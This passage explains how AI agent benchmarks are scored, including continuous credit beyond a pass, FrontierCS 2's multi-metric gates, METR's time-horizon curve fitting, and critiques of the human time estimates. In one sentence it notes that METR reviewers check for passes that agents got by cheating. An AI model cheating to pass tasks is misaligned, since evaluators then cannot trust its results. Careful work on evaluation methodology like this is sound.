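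The upper limit keeps weak reference solutions from inflating scores. One SWE-fficiency task has an expert solution only 1.001 times as fast as the original, so an agent that doubled the original speed would score about 693 without a limit. The limit of 3 is a convention, but only 4% of ALE-Bench runs reached it, and changing it left the tiers the same. Quantities with no natural zero, such as some competition metrics, need a linear version of the score.

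Giving credit beyond a pass can favor the wrong agent if a benchmark publishes only the average score. An agent that matches the reference on all ten tasks averages 1.0, while one that scores 3 on five tasks and fails the others averages 1.5. A user who needs all ten done would want the first agent. Dong and colleagues therefore rank agents first by the share of runs that pass and only then by average score. They report cost separately because combining it with the score mostly ranked models by how cheap they were.

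The main limit is that few agent tasks measure a quantity. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, only 18 of the 89 tasks compare a number with a threshold, and samples from SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld-Verified and τ²-bench contained no such tasks. The expense claim doesn't measure a quantity either. Once the amounts are correct and the manager has approved the claim, the agent can't improve the result, though it can still finish faster or more cheaply. Work that a judge grades against a list of criteria also lacks a single quantity.

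When a task measures a quantity as well as pass or fail, agents that all pass can still differ widely. Dong and colleagues reran 13 of the 18 Terminal-Bench tasks with four models, three times each. Pass rates couldn't separate Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a task that involved speeding up an investment portfolio calculation, all nine of their runs passed, but the median speed-up was 10.9 times for Opus and 1.3 times for the other two. Across all the tasks, however, the measured quantity separated only one of the tied pairs, and among passing runs alone it separated none. Three runs per task can show differences between passing agents on particular tasks, but they can't support a new ranking.

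### When a better score is still a failure

Credit beyond a pass is harder to define when a task is scored on several quantities. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng et al., 2026) has 48 tasks, nearly all made by deleting the main contribution from the code released with a computer science paper. The agent has five hours to write a replacement. It passes only if its version beats the researchers' original code on every metric and every test workload, including some workloads it never sees. Beating the original on a metric means meeting a set threshold, which for some quality measures allows a small loss.

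Twelve agents attempted each of 48 tasks once. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 58% of the tasks, every other agent passed fewer than half, and all twelve failed the same 16 tasks. With 48 runs per agent, the 95% interval for the best result is roughly 44% to 71%.

Each task also has a final score from 0 to 100, which combines the metrics. Most runs that beat the original code on this score failed because they missed a threshold on at least one metric or workload. Some runs passed with a final score no higher than the original's.

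In one task, agents try to improve a method that speeds up video generation by estimating part of the calculation. Each clip must be generated faster than with the original code and stay within narrow limits on three measures of image quality. GPT-6 Astra's version was faster on every clip and, on average, closer to the result of the full calculation. It failed because two clips missed an image-quality limit, and no other agent passed. Whether it was fair to fail GPT-6 Astra depends on whether a viewer would notice the fault in those two clips.

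The combined score can also fail to reflect what is most useful about a pass. In another task, agents had to improve a system that lets someone look up a database entry without revealing which one. Muse Wonder 1.0 shrank each lookup far more than any other passing agent, but GPT-6.1 Sol scored slightly higher with a much smaller reduction. Mang and colleagues discovered the better method only by reading the code. In a network circuit task, the score ranked Opus 5.5 first for speed even though its circuit was the largest that passed. Mang and colleagues recommend reporting such drawbacks next to the pass.

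To apply the formula from Dong and colleagues to tasks like these, a benchmark builder has to decide which metrics belong in the gate and which one determines extra credit. With image quality in the gate and speed determining extra credit, Astra's video method would still score zero. Averaging all the metrics would let higher speed offset worse image quality.

Mang and colleagues instead use a statistical model similar to the one at the start of this section, but with a separate difficulty for each part of a task. The model takes into account which metrics each run beat and how far its score was from the original's, so failed runs also help distinguish agents. A ten-point difference on the resulting scale multiplies the odds of beating any metric by about 2.7. The strongest agent can handle a task of median difficulty about half the time, so better agents could still score higher. But the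 estimates are so uncertain that the scale can distinguish only agents that are far apart.

### Task length as a common scale

Time horizons can be used to compare weak and strong agents using only passes and failures. The tasks take humans anywhere from seconds to many hours, so most agents usually pass some and usually fail others. Each agent's result is expressed as a length of human work, which is easier to interpret than a percentage on one benchmark.

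*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's procedure. Skilled contractors attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. When it has no reliable measurement, it uses an expert's estimate or a time from quality testing. An agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for passes it got by cheating.

Some tasks produce a continuous result, such as the accuracy of a trained model. METR counts such a result as a pass if it reaches a set threshold. If the threshold is 80% accuracy, runs that reach 60%, 79% and 95% become two failures and one pass. This hides the difference between the first two runs, and lowering the threshold to 75% would make the second a pass even though the agent hadn't changed. On METR's tasks, however, Dong and colleagues found three tiers both with pass or fail scoring and with credit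 up to the reference, so converting results to pass or fail seems to make the leading models only slightly harder to separate.

The next step is to fit a curve to the chance of success *p* on tasks that take a person time *t*:

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *b* × log₂(*t*)

*α* measures the agent's strength, and *b* measures how quickly its odds of success fall as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. The horizon at another success rate *s* is the 50% horizon divided by 2^(ln(*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)) ÷ *b*).

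*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists GPT-5's horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of about 5.5, while the half-life model predicts a factor of three. The two figures imply that *b* is about 0.56, so each doubling of task length reduces the odds of success by about 43%. Extending the same curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could change the result.

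The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long people take, and agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. An agent's success rate can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 passed every run on about a third, failed every run on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so an employee who knows the code might need less time.

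### What critics dispute

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question whether human time measures difficulty evenly. They reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and allowed the relationship between human time and difficulty to curve, which predicted results on held-out tasks better than a straight line did. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely harder for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

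The human times are uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks had no valid measured time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through METR's analysis. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and an error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. That makes the trend more trustworthy than any single horizon, unless METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

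How motivated the human participants are also affects comparisons between agents and people. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* uses an alternative horizon, the task length at which an agent's success curve crosses the human one. The figure in the title is absurdly large because Claude had roughly caught up with METR's human results, so the curves barely cross. If better-paid people did about twice as well on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by the same measure would be only 35.9 minutes.

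Another objection is that a few tasks can decide the result. *How to game the METR plot* points out that an early version of the suite had very few tasks of two to four hours, most of them cybersecurity contests. A developer could lengthen a model's horizon by training it on such contests.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's horizons are too limited a guide to ordinary work. Naam compared extrapolations of METR's results with data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. For the leading models in September, the extrapolation gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

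Some of this gap is expected. The 26.7 hours is a projection from a different index of AI capabilities, so the comparison doesn't test METR's measurements. The companies' tasks are also less clearly defined, and METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic checks score it. Naam's figures are a good reason not to read a horizon as the amount of office work an agent can take over, but they don't show that the ranking of models on METR's tasks is wrong.

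### How far METR trusts the latest estimates

Time horizons are also hard to estimate when an agent passes nearly all the tasks. The point where its curve falls to 50% then lies near or beyond the longest tasks, and the estimate depends on a handful of failures. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The enlarged suite still had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do.

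*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the figure literally, partly because the human times for long tasks are more often guesses. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a curve-fitting mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models.

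In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. A horizon above 16 hours supports the claim that a model can do very long software tasks, but it can't be used to rank two models that are both above that threshold.

On 20 November, METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that requires judgement. In one task, they had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff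 considered none of them useful. When every design fails, a count of useful designs can't show which model came closest, so reviewers would need to give finer grades to compare models on such work.
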